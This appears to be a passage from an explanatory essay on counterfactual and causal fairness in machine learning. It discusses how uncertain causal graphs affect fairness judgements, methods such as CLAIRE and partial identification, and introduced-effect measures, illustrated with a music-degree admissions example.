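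Some recent work on fairness accepts part of the objection. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) treats protected attributes as social constructs and concludes that a person's other features should change along with them. Counterfactual fairness already does this for effects of A. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) criticises causal methods for focusing only on the protected attribute and proposes also modelling the social conditions around people. For the music degree, these conditions could include the lessons that local schools offer.

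### Fair models when the graph is uncertain

A wrong graph can make a biased model look fair. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the kind of car a person buys. Changing race from 0 to 1 raises each of the other three variables by one unit. An analyst who reverses the last arrow will think that the car affects salary and that race does not affect the car. A model that predicts salary from the car alone will then seem counterfactually fair, although changing a person's race would change the prediction by one unit.

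Such mistakes are hard to detect. Kusner and colleagues note that data generally cannot refute counterfactual assumptions, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same probabilities. They describe three levels of assumption. At the weakest, the developer needs to know just which recorded variables A does not influence, and uses only those. The next level adds hidden variables and their probabilistic relationships to the recorded ones, and the strongest specifies exact equations.

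"Counterfactual Fairness" assumes in its law school example that race and sex influence every recorded mark, so the weakest level of assumptions leaves a model with no inputs. A model that inferred a hidden variable for knowledge had a typical error of 0.929, and a model with exact equations had one of 0.918. The exact equations required stronger assumptions and made the predictions slightly more accurate, but this does not show that those assumptions were true.

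Ma and colleagues try to achieve counterfactual fairness without a known causal graph. Their method, CLAIRE, generates counterfactual versions of each person from the data and trains a model to make similar predictions for all versions of the same person. It also excludes variables whose relationship to the outcome differs between groups, assuming that the direct causes of an outcome work the same way in every group. They report that CLAIRE outperformed existing methods on simulated and real data, but acknowledge that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model.

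The music degree would be a difficult case for this approach. The relationship between the initial and final scores differs between men and women, which correctly suggests that the first score does not cause the second. But the initial score is the college's only evidence of aptitude, so a model without it would have nothing to learn from. CLAIRE, however, is designed to recover hidden causes from the recorded variables related to them.

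Counterfactual fairness in its original form requires the complete causal model, as *FairPFN* (2025) notes. Plecko and Bareinboim's framework requires less, because the analyst only has to sort the variables into groups. But their results assume that no hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, and aptitude is such a factor.

Another approach is to keep several graphs and compare the results. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two causal models, one with a direct arrow from gender to the outcome and one without it. In a counterfactual comparison, women were 15 percentage points less likely than men to reach a cut-off of 0.70 under the model with the arrow, and 3.7 points more likely under the model without it. An auditor who reported only one of these results would hide the disagreement. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025)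 calculates a range of possible values when the data do not determine a single one.

Kusner and colleagues also mention a way to make a predictor approximately fair under several causal models. In the example with the biased final test, becoming a man would raise a woman's initial score by 1 under the causal model in which her aptitude also changes, and by 1.5 under the one in which it does not. A linear predictor can be exactly fair under both causal models only if it ignores the initial score (X) and gender (A). But the prediction X − 0.625A would fall by 0.25 under the first and rise by 0.25 under the second. Its average squared error is only 0.016, so a college that tolerates differences of 0.25 could use it without choosing between the causal models.

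### Results that do not need causal claims

Many results about the music degree hold even if gender is not a cause of anything. Ashurst and colleagues note that their results on introduced total variation also apply to ordinary Bayesian networks, in which arrows only describe probabilities. For example, reversing the arrow from aptitude to the final score makes no causal sense, but the new graph implies the same independences and the same best predictions. A developer who knows the probabilities but not the graph can still use conditional independence to rule out an incentive to introduce a gap.

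| Result | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model that uses only X has a gender gap of 0.8 | Probabilities of A, X and Y |
| Adding gender removes this gap | Probabilities of A, X and Y |
| The label check passes and the conditional check fails | Probabilities of A, X and Y |
| The initial score is a collider | The causal Markov condition and faithfulness |
| Blind marking would remove the gap | Biased marking as the cause of the gap |
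| The model with both inputs is counterfactually fair | Assumptions about the same person with a different gender |
| The arrow from gender to the initial score is unfair | Knowledge of its cause and a moral judgement |

A college that accepts Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection can therefore still measure how far its model underpredicts women. But it would still have to justify which students it compares, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that statistical adjustment for features related to race or sex involves the same mistake.

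Another measure from Ashurst and colleagues, the path-specific introduced effect, does require causal claims. It is the size of A's effect on the prediction along chosen paths, minus the size of its effect on the outcome along the corresponding paths. In their example of reviewers who favour men, gender has no effect on the reviewers' scores through the degree, but an effect of 0.72 on the model's predictions, because the model penalises statistics degrees. The path-specific introduced effect is therefore 0.72, while the introduced total variation is −1.28 because the reviewers' overall gap was larger than the model's. A developer who looked only at the overall gap would think the model had reduced the bias, and would miss the new penalty on a degree that women choose more often.

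In the music degree example, both measures equal 0.8. They would differ if A were religion and its link with the initial score came only from education. With the same probabilities, the introduced total variation would still be 0.8, but the path-specific introduced effect would be zero, because changing a student's religion would not change the initial score or the prediction.
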